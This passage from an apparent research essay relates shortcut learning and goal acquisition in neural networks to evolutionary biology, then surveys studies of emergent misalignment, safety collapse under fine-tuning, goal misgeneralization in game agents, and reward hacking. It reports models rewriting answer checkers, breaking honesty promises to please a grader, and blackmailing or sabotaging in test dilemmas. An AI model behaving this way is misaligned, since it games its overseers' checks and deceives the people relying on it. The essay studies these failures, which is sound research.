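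Models represented both linguistic and surface features after relatively little pretraining, but RoBERTa began to favour linguistic rules only after more than a billion words. When the surface rule concerned particular words, the standard RoBERTa model usually followed the linguistic rule, even if every fine-tuning example fit both rules. The mouse in the maze, whose training was equally ambiguous, followed the shortcut instead.

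Pretraining can therefore raise the availability of an intended feature relative to a shortcut. Both kinds of feature were decodable early, so measuring decodability did not reveal this change. This may be because a decoder can detect a feature that makes up only a small part of the network's activity, whereas the experiments on scale suggest that a network relies more on features that make up a larger part.

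Pretraining doesn't remove shortcuts, however. *UNMASK* (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained language models to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Both models used shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from the other, and changing the overlap shifted the predicted probability by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. One of the models, BERT, also used three shortcuts that the other did not.

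*FiLoRA* (2026) found that removing shortcut cues often changed the answers of models given ordinary fine-tuning, and also of models that were only prompted. Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so the second result suggests that some reliance on shortcuts comes from pretraining.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three fine-tuning methods on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with misleading patterns in either 10 or 90 percent of the data. Models often, but not always, did worse when more of the data contained these patterns, and no method was best in every case. These results are for models that had finished training, so most of the direct evidence about the order of learning still comes from small networks that start from random parameters.

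The order of learning may also mean something different in fine-tuning, because the network can already have the intended feature before it learns the shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) therefore divides shortcut learning in fine-tuned vision models into strengthening the shortcut and degrading the intended feature.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that causal and spurious features enter a model at the same time, because gradient updates don't depend on whether a feature is a cause or only a correlate. The paper is right about the updates, but features that start together can still grow at very different speeds, as they did in the two-feature example.

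### Immediate gain, simplicity or slope?

A network learns a shortcut before the intended rule when the shortcut's advantage in ease is larger than its disadvantage in accuracy. Like the two-feature example, the calculations by Qiu et al. and Hermann et al. multiply a measure of accuracy by a measure of ease, although the exact formulas differ. In each case, the network relies more on the feature that its early updates strengthen fastest.

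Simplicity matters mainly because it tends to make a feature easier to extract. Enlarging a circle makes a network rely more on the rule about its colour, even though the rule is no simpler. Only one of the two networks that Murali and colleagues compared used the white patch, though it was equally simple for both.

The size of the eventual gain in accuracy is a poor guide to which feature a network learns first. In the noisy experiment by Shah and colleagues, a simple feature competed with 49 others that were each more accurate. If each feature were a single mutation whose advantage equaled its gain in accuracy over guessing, the simple feature would have an advantage of 45 percentage points and each of the others 50. By Gillespie's odds, the simple feature would then fix first less than 2 percent of the time. But networks of every size tested relied on it.

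A defender of the biological theory could reply that a seven-slab rule would take several mutations, so it would arise far less often than a single cut-off. Selection might well reach the simple feature first too, then. But how often each feature arises, rather than the size of its gain, would explain the order, and someone would have to estimate that frequency separately for every feature.

The formulas describe small learning rates or the first moments of training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that large learning rates make networks less dependent on shortcuts. Two networks trained on the same data, with the same slopes at the start, could therefore still differ in how much they rely on the shortcut if their learning rates differ.

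## What corresponds to pleiotropy in a neural network?

The closest counterpart of pleiotropy in a neural network is the effect of one parameter update on many outputs. A network uses the same parameters for every input, so a step that corrects its answer to one question also shifts its answers to others. Training one behaviour can therefore produce another that nobody trained for, because the two share parameters.

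### How one training step moves other outputs

The neural tangent kernel measures how far a step taken for one input moves the output on another. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and let ∇f(x) list the slope of that output with respect to each parameter. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

which means multiplying the two slopes for each parameter and adding up the results. Suppose a network with two parameters has slopes of 3 and 1 on one picture, and 1 and 2 on another. The kernel between the pictures is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and the kernel of the first picture with itself is 3² + 1² = 10. A small gradient step that raises the output on the first picture by 0.10 then raises the output on the second by 0.05. If the kernel between them were zero, the second output would stay put, and if it were negative, it would fall.

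Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, uses handwritten digits to show that training a network on one example can change its output on others. After one step of training on a picture of a 4, the network also gave a higher probability to "4" for a picture of a 9, which looks similar. Its output for a picture of a 0 hardly changed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to how training on one prompt affects the response to another in language models that refuse harmless requests.

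The kernel depends on the current parameters, so it can change during training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. When they trained two finite networks for 200 steps, the kernel stayed almost fixed in the one with 10,000 units per layer but grew noticeably in the one with 500. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language models changes the kernel's size but leaves its pattern nearly the same, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99 (1 would mean an identical pattern).

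### The G-matrix and Lande's equation

Biologists describe side effects between traits with the genetic covariance matrix, or G-matrix. Its diagonal entries give the heritable variation in each trait, and its off-diagonal entries give how far heritable variation in one trait goes together with variation in another. Pleiotropy is one source of these covariances. Lande's equation uses the G-matrix to predict how a population's average traits change in one generation:

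Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here β is the selection gradient, which Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, defines through the regression of relative fitness on the traits. Each entry is the effect of one trait on fitness with the others held constant. For a small gradient step with learning rate η, the corresponding equation for a network is

Δf = −ηKg,

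where g lists how steeply the loss rises with each output.

| | Evolution | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The average of each trait | The output on each input |
| Pressure for change | Selection gradient, β | Slope of the loss, −g |
| What carries the pressure from one to another | G-matrix | Neural tangent kernel |

In both equations, a trait or output can change without any pressure on it, or against the pressure on it. Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, found cases of this in a fast-growing relative of the turnip. Over nine generations with bumblebees as pollinators, selection acted directly against three scent compounds. The compounds still increased, because their genetic links to favoured traits outweighed that direct selection.

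The predictions are far from perfect, though. When Zu and colleagues bred plants to be shorter, Lande's equation predicted smaller flowers, but the flowers became larger.

Mallard, Afonso and colleagues (2023), in *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, followed worms for 50 generations as they adapted to salty conditions. Selection measured in the ancestral worms predicted the overall direction of evolution, but individual traits sometimes moved in the opposite direction. One combination of movement traits and body size accounted for about 75 percent of the ancestral genetic variation in high salt, and the direction of selection only partly matched that combination.

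Researchers who compare the two equations caution that systems described by equations of the same form may not change in the same way. One difference is that G describes variation among the members of a population, which selection can use up. In the plants that Zu and colleagues bred for height, the genetic variance in height fell to about 2.8 cm², compared with about 23 cm² in the control plants. The kernel describes a single network, and training does not use it up in this way.

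Both matrices can also change direction. In the experiments reported in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), the kernel became better aligned with the answers the network was learning, especially at large learning rates. According to Mallard and colleagues, the evidence that G-matrices come to align with selection is mixed. This comparison is separate from the earlier equivalence proofs, which concern the direction of the average step.

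### Two behaviours and one kernel

Take a network with two behaviours, each measured by a number that starts at 0, and suppose the kernel stays fixed at

| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour 1** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Behaviour 2** | 0.6 | 1 |

Training moves behaviour 1 towards 1 with a loss of half the squared error, and no training example involves behaviour 2. With very small steps and suitable units of time, the two behaviours, f₁ and f₂, follow

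df₁/dt = 1 − f₁

df₂/dt = 0.6(1 − f₁).

Behaviour 2 always moves 0.6 times as far as behaviour 1, so it ends at 0.6. If the off-diagonal entry were 0.3, behaviour 2 would end at 0.3. Biologists make a similar comparison when they set the off-diagonal entries of G to zero and recalculate the response to selection. *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass* does this for body mass and shinbone length.

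Now suppose the training data also covers behaviour 2. The data might reward moving it to 1 as well, or keeping it at 0.

| Training data | Time for behaviour 1 to reach 0.9 | Final value of behaviour 2 | Length of the total parameter change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves both behaviours to 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Moves behaviour 1 to 1, ignores behaviour 2 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Moves behaviour 1 to 1, keeps behaviour 2 at 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.25 |

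Training behaviour 2 to stay at 0 eventually works, but behaviour 2 first rises to about 0.24. Behaviour 1 also takes nearly three times as long as when both behaviours move together, because training has to change one without changing the other. The more closely the behaviours are linked, the longer this takes and the further the parameters have to move. With an off-diagonal entry of 0.9, behaviour 1 would take about 16 units of time to reach 0.9, and the parameters would have to move 2.3 times as far as when the data ignores behaviour 2.

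### Does sharing favour narrow or broad solutions?

The biological argument about pleiotropy seems to favour narrow proxies, because changes with few side effects are safer. By the same reasoning, a network might learn narrow tricks before a general rule, since learning each trick leaves the network's other behaviour unchanged.

Gradient descent often favours broad changes, however, because the slopes from different training examples add up. Suppose a network could improve on each of 100 examples by adjusting a separate parameter, or on all of them by adjusting one shared parameter. If each example contributes a slope of 1, the shared parameter has a slope of 100 and each separate parameter has a slope of 1. A parameter's contribution to the fall in loss is proportional to its slope squared, so the shared parameter contributes 100 times as much as all the separate ones combined (100² = 10,000,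 compared with 100 × 1² = 100).

The shared parameter can keep its advantage even if it harms many of the examples. If it helps 60 and harms 40, its total slope is 20 and its contribution is 400, still four times that of the separate parameters. The advantage disappears only when it helps 55 and harms 45.

Narrow changes probably matter more later in training. Once a network answers most examples correctly, the loss gradient soon opposes a shared change that disturbs those answers, but not a change that affects only the remaining errors. This would fit the networks described earlier that learned a shortcut and then memorised its exceptions.

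A proxy can be as broad as the target, so breadth does not distinguish them. For example, a model can flatter the user or be honest in almost any conversation. Suppose a shared change towards the target helps all 100 examples, while one towards an equally available proxy helps 99 and harms one. Their contributions are 10,000 (100²) and 9,604 (98²). A broad proxy that rarely fails in training therefore contributes almost as much as the target, and a small advantage in availability is enough to put it ahead, whereas a narrow proxy would need a much larger advantage.

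### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of a broad side effect in a language model. Betley and co-authors fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Later studies produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

If the kernel picture is right, the effect should be strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested something close to this on 822 prompts from real users. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they used another model to score how harmful the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and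 dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. For the original models, the correlation was −0.07.

The true correlation is probably weaker than −0.73. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, and both choices tend to make the correlation stronger. Open-ended prompts were also closer to the three advice datasets, so openness may explain part of the correlation for those datasets, though it does not seem to explain the correlation for insecure code. Distance between patterns of activity is also only a stand-in for the kernel, which depends on gradients.

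The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content. Advice-format data, which is closer to the test questions, caused more misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5 percent.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. At the last word or word fragment of each prompt, the shifts on test prompts were closer to those on training prompts when the prompts had more in common to begin with. A kernel with large off-diagonal entries would produce this pattern.

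#### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the training data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or by learning to be harmful in general. Soligo, Turner and co-authors compared these two solutions in work they began in 2025. To get the narrow solution, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers in other fields, as in the last row of the table for the two-behaviour example.

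They then compared the solutions on efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a parameter change of a given size, and stability is how well the solution survives random disturbances to the parameters. The general solution did better on both. In the two-behaviour example, efficiency corresponds to the length of the parameter change, which is 1.25 for the narrow solution and 1.12 for the one that moves both behaviours. The gap would be wider if the penalty protected many linked behaviours instead of one.

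Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports 29 schedules, and none of them improved behaviour outside the training field while keeping the training loss similar or lower. This fits the idea that the narrow solution is hard to reach, but the schedules were tested on only one model, trained on one kind of advice.

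Researchers disagree about how general the general solution is. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned only through very small components added to nine layers. They argued that models trained on different harmful data come to represent misalignment in much the same way, as a direction in their internal activity. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but found almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).

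When they removed the medical-advice model's own direction from it, its share of misaligned answers fell from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the share to 15.3 percent. So fine-tuning does not seem to make models misaligned through a single mechanism. The change is broad, but how broad depends on the training data.

Some of the evidence is also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. With lengths matched, the researchers could again misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

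Emergent misalignment is good evidence that a broad solution can be easier to learn than a narrow one, but it doesn't show that proxies come before targets. The same mechanism could spread honesty from a few training topics to many others. (Reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in how its developers score it, can also have broad effects.)

### Side effects that appear only later

With a fixed kernel, every side effect of training can be seen at the first step. If the kernel between a task and a safety behaviour is zero, training on the task never changes the behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could start with a kernel of zero and still damage the behaviour.

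Their theory starts from the finding that fine-tuning on harmless data often makes models more willing to answer harmful requests. This is puzzling because earlier work found that removing a particular 3 percent of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, which suggests that only a small set of directions in parameter space matters for safety. A random update would barely move the model along those directions. If 1,000 out of a billion directions were sensitive, they would receive on average a millionth of the update's squared length.

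Springer and colleagues propose that this happens when three conditions hold:

- A few directions account for nearly all of the safety behaviour's sensitivity to parameter changes.
- The first fine-tuning steps are almost at right angles to those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them.

A model with two parameters shows how the third condition works. Let *a* be a parameter that helps with the new task and *b* one that the safety behaviour depends on, both measured from their values before fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is

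L = −a − c·a·b.

At the start *a* and *b* are both 0, so the slope for *b* is zero and training moves only *a*. But *b* becomes useful to the task as *a* grows, as with the earlier pair of parameters that needed each other. After a short time t, *a* is about t and *b* is about ct²/2. If moving *b* costs the safety behaviour λb²/2, the damage is

λc²t⁴/8.

With λ = 100 and c = 0.5, the damage is about 0.0003 at time 0.1, 0.005 at time 0.2 and 0.08 at time 0.4. Each doubling of training time multiplies the damage by 16, so it could look like a sudden failure after a safe start. The kernel entry that links the task to the safety parameter starts at zero and grows to about c·a.

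Springer and colleagues prove the same fourth-power growth, as a lower bound for short training times, whenever the three conditions hold. They call the damage inevitable under those conditions, but the third already assumes that the path bends towards the sensitive directions, and the theorem does not show how often this happens in real fine-tuning. The near-constant kernels in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* suggest that the path often bends only slightly, although a small change in the whole kernel could still be large for a few safety behaviours.

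Their experiments confirm that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they do not test the fourth-power law. They fine-tuned two small language models on several datasets and scored the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the scores when fine-tuning could change all the parameters:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
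| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. For most datasets, this overlap separated dangerous fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. It did not work well for low-rank adaptation, which saves resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning the Llama model this way on the dialogue summaries or the maths problems left its score at 1.10, so harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken safety. Calculating the overlap requires the fine-tuned model's weights, so developers could use it to flag a risky model before testing its behaviour, but not before training it.

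### Where the analogy fails

Mutations arise regardless of their side effects, but gradient descent adds up the slopes from the training examples before each step, so the step already balances the good effects on those examples against the bad. This is one reason it avoids most of the cost of complexity. In practice each step uses only a small batch, so it can harm examples outside the batch, but steps on later batches counteract this.

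Effects outside the training data do not influence gradient descent. In the two-behaviour example, behaviour 2 drifted to 0.6 when no training data covered it and returned to 0 when some did. The same is true of natural selection, which does not act on effects that would appear only in environments the population has never encountered.

Developers can make the training loss reflect some side effects by mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data. According to *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, studies have produced conflicting results on whether this prevents emergent misalignment. Much of the conflict comes from the tests, since longer test prompts substantially change the amount of misalignment measured.

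A network's behavior in a situation that training never covered depends on which training inputs the kernel links most strongly to that situation. Like the training mazes of Langosco and colleagues, a maze with the cheese on the left has both an upper right corner and cheese. Training will have taught the mouse to run to the corner if the kernel mostly reflects the shared corner, or left to the cheese if it mostly reflects the cheese.

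## Which goals do trained agents and language models acquire first?

A small agent trained from scratch can learn to pursue a proxy before it learns to pursue the target, but language models often do their tasks properly for a while before they learn to cheat. Only a few studies have tracked goals during training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) points out that research on language models' values has mostly tested finished models. Most experiments on game-playing agents have also tested finished agents.

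### Why goals are hard to date

An agent's behaviour shows whether it is pursuing the proxy or the target only in situations where the two call for different actions. To find out when the agent acquired each goal, researchers have to save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and test each copy in such situations. They also have to keep the agent from learning from these tests, because that learning would change the order in which it acquires the goals.

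An agent's success rate can be a misleading measure of what it seeks. *CoinRun* describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels of the coin game, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed at random, the agent collected it in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and it kept running past the coin instead of seeking it out.

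Early checkpoints are harder still to interpret, because a barely trained agent may be too incompetent to reach either the proxy or the target.

Parts of the same agent can also favour different things. The coin-game agent that Langosco and colleagues trained had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The actor, however, simply moved right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

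Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured goals as a set of strengths. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses in mazes, then gave each agent 100 trials with each of 276 pairs of objects. From these choices they calculated a score for every object. For about 90 percent of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

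An agent trained to find red crosses can value both redness and crosses. In a simple version of Brown and Young's model, each feature's share of the value is proportional to the square of its salience. If shape has a salience of 2 and colour has a salience of 1, a blue cross gets 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring gets 1/5. Shape usually mattered more than colour in their experiments, but colour can also dominate. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

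In this model, the value of the more salient feature grows faster from the start. But Brown and Young tested their agents only after complete stages of training, so they did not observe this growth directly.

### What CoinRun can show about order

In the coin game, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues first trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, then varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted an agent as pursuing the wrong goal if it reached the end of the level without getting the coin, and counted deaths and getting stuck separately.

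Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the first kind of failure, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

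Like the earlier maze figures, these results come from fully trained agents, so they show how much variety was enough to produce coin-seeking but not which goal the agents learned first.

Another game from the same paper gives a stronger reason to expect agents to learn the proxy first. An agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. An agent must pick up a key before it can open its first chest, so key-collecting plausibly developed first. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may find a proxy easier to learn when it comes up more often than the reward. But they did not test this agent during training either.

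### The corner first, then the cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, ran the clearest test of which goals agents acquire first. They simplified the cheese game to an 11 by 11 grid with no inner walls. The cheese could be on any square in a share α of training episodes and was in the top left corner in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could examine what a checkpoint would do in every one.

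With α = 0.6, networks typically went through three phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The mouse seeks the proxy in the first two phases. In phase 2, for example, if it starts above the cheese, it moves up, away from the cheese. In one run, the network was a corner-seeker at checkpoint 2,000 and became a cheese-seeker with more training.

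The proxy came first even though the cheese was usually outside the corner. The argument that proxies come first assumed that the proxy agrees with the target in most of the training data, but this result suggests that a very easy proxy can come first even without agreeing that often. Variety in the cheese's position did matter at the extremes. Networks never got beyond corner-seeking when the cheese was always in the corner. When it was equally likely to be anywhere, training gave them no reason to favour the corner, and Elliott and colleagues report that the corner phases do not develop.

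Networks entered phase 1 early in all twelve combinations of settings for which the researchers measured the timing. How soon they left it depended on the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards worth less. Cheese reached after T moves is worth γ^(T−1). Suppose the cheese is in the corner and the mouse starts five squares below and five to the right of it. A direct route takes 10 moves. The random route takes about 12.5 on average, because once the mouse reaches one of the two walls, half its moves run into it. With γ = 0.98, the direct route earns about 0.83 and the random one about 0.79. With γ = 0.99, the difference is about half as large.

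Networks with a higher γ did take longer to reach phase 2. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, they skipped that phase and went straight from drifting towards the corner to seeking the cheese. A proxy-seeking phase can therefore disappear when it improves too little on the previous phase.

#### Simplicity or slope?

Elliott and colleagues explain the order by simplicity. Their measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings perform almost equally well. They prove that an idealised Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible parameter settings at once, trades complexity against regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward). It prefers the simpler policy until the number of episodes, n, satisfies

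n / ln n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

The difference in complexity between phases 2 and 3 is about 203. If seeking the cheese lowered regret by 0.1, the learner would switch after about 20,000 episodes; if it lowered regret by only 0.01, the learner would switch after about 250,000. Reducing the difference in regret to a tenth would therefore make the proxy last about twelve times as long, close to the tenfold increase in the earlier two-feature example.

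The formula does not describe gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two open. Steep slopes could explain the same order. Moving up or left regardless of where the cheese is requires only a fixed preference among four moves, so a network can learn to do it before it can use the picture at all.

The proxy also had an unusually large advantage in this experiment. In an open grid, a mouse that keeps moving up and left always reaches the corner, but this strategy would not work in a maze with inner walls.

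### When language models begin to cheat

Language models trained with rewards sometimes learn the target first. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine several numbers to reach a total. Each model could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the program that checked its answer. Training rewarded passing the check. The researchers also recorded whether the answer solved the original puzzle, but did not use this in the reward.

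Of eight models trained directly with this reward, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles. Those six could have cheated on every puzzle, so their behaviour was target-seeking in this setting. They may have behaved this way without any commitment to honesty, because a model that never tries to edit the checker is never rewarded for doing so.

Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, of which about 1.2 percent, or roughly 190, involved cheating. These models still hardly ever cheated when training with rewards began, but several started cheating within 100 steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96 percent of puzzles by the end, while Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat. In some models cheating spread after honest performance had levelled off, while others abandoned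 correct solutions they had been producing.

The examples affected both whether and how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the checker to accept anything. A smaller model that learned to cheat without the examples changed the puzzle's total to a number it could reach.

Among models fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions, those whose sets contained 10 or 20 percent cheating examples began to cheat sooner than those with 5 percent. In shortcut-learning terms, the examples made the proxy more available. This helps explain why the proxy and the intended goal can be learned in a different order than in the cheese game. Running to the corner is easier for an untrained network than finding the cheese, whereas a pretrained model may more readily attempt a puzzle in the ordinary way than attack the checker.

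#### Chance and the order of training

Training with rewards also brings back chance, which ordinary gradient descent largely lacks. A model can be rewarded only for answers it produces, so a rare way of cheating has to appear before training can strengthen it, just as a beneficial mutation has to appear before selection can spread it.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded the behaviour of coding models at every step of 325 training runs, which averaged roughly 250 attempts per step. At that rate, a form of cheating that occurs in one attempt in 10,000 would first appear after about 40 steps on average, or after about ten with four times as many attempts. In these runs, cheating did take over sooner when models made more attempts at each problem.

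Deng and colleagues defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the attempts involved cheating. Onset varied between runs with identical settings, and models that cheated more at the start did not always reach it sooner. The learning rate and the order of the problems also mattered. Moving from easy problems to hard ones made cheating worse, perhaps because honest attempts receive less reward as the problems get harder.

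They then built a simulator that tracks how likely each problem is to draw a correct answer, a cheat or some other response. Trained on runs with a small model, it predicted when cheating would typically begin in a larger one with an error of about 11 percent, compared with about 24 percent for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. The researchers also used the simulator to find problem orders that roughly doubled the length of training before cheating took over. The timing is therefore partly predictable, but not from the model's initial behavior alone.

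#### What changes when cheating appears

Learning to cheat can coincide with other kinds of misbehaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) used coding environments from the company's own training. The model had first read documents describing ways to cheat. When it learned to use these methods during reinforcement learning, its results on tests for other misbehaviour, including sabotage, worsened at about the same time. This resembles emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, except that the model found the bad behaviour through its own attempts.

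*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the main direction of parameter changes at checkpoints 20 and 80. The similarity was about 0.8 across nearly all parts of the network in a run without cheating, and about 0.2 lower in a run with cheating. Learning to cheat may therefore involve a change in direction, not just further movement in the same one, although two runs are limited evidence.

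A more general pursuit of reward can also develop late. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned some copies of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and other copies on documents in which the two were reversed. They then tested the copies on a coding task that a model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

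Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often. The late checkpoint broke it 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty had come to depend on what it had learned about the grader's rewards. In this case, a sophisticated proxy, the grader's approval, gained influence during training rather than having it from the start. The comparison covers only two checkpoints and one kind of promise, so it can't show how gradual the change was.

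Models may also learn some simpler proxies only after becoming competent. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained models to use tools on questions with superficial cues that tended to accompany a particular tool. The models learned to follow the cue instead of judging whether they needed the tool, though this shortcut largely disappeared when cue and task matched less than about 80 percent of the time. The paper suggests that models may become more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. Adding a reward for using tools only when necessary removed the shortcuts without reducing performance.

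### What a pretrained model brings with it

In situations that later training did not cover, a pretrained language model's behaviour may come largely from pretraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The models' earlier safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, but in these tests they acted on their own with tools.

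Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training the underlying model on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar dilemmas. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

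They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. About 10,000 examples of the model refusing to misbehave lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model had learned something closer to behaving well in this kind of scenario than to the intended goal.

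Training on material unlike the test generalized better. In another dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave them thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test result as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did best overall in an automated audit. A high score on the original test could therefore come from either a narrow habit or a broader change, and the difference was visible only in the audits.

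This method doesn't always work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final training. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in similar settings, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training with rewards, but they used different documents and models.

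Even after a model was trained on documents about the constitution, its answers about its own beliefs differed from its answers about what Claude believes. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted Claude's character. A model can therefore learn how it is meant to behave without fully adopting that character.

Pretraining and early fine-tuning can still determine which behaviour develops first. In *Countdown-Code*, about 190 cheating examples had almost no visible effect until training with rewards began. Several models then learned to cheat within 100 steps. Researchers who tested only checkpoints from the reward training would correctly identify when the cheating began but not where it came from.

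## Does a proxy that is learned first stay?

A proxy that a network learns first continues to determine its behaviour if later training doesn't favour the target over the proxy. If training does favour the target, the target can usually replace the proxy, though this may take a long time. In biology, early mutations can be harder to replace, because one mutation can make an otherwise beneficial one harmful.

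### Early mutations that block later ones

Under sign epistasis, a mutation is beneficial alongside some mutations and harmful alongside others, so the order of mutations matters. Biologists call a path accessible if every step raises fitness.

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations in beta-lactamase, an enzyme bacteria use to break down penicillin and related drugs. Together, the mutations raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold, and they could arise in 120 orders. The researchers built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured the resistance of each. Resistance increased at every step in only 18 of the 120 orders.

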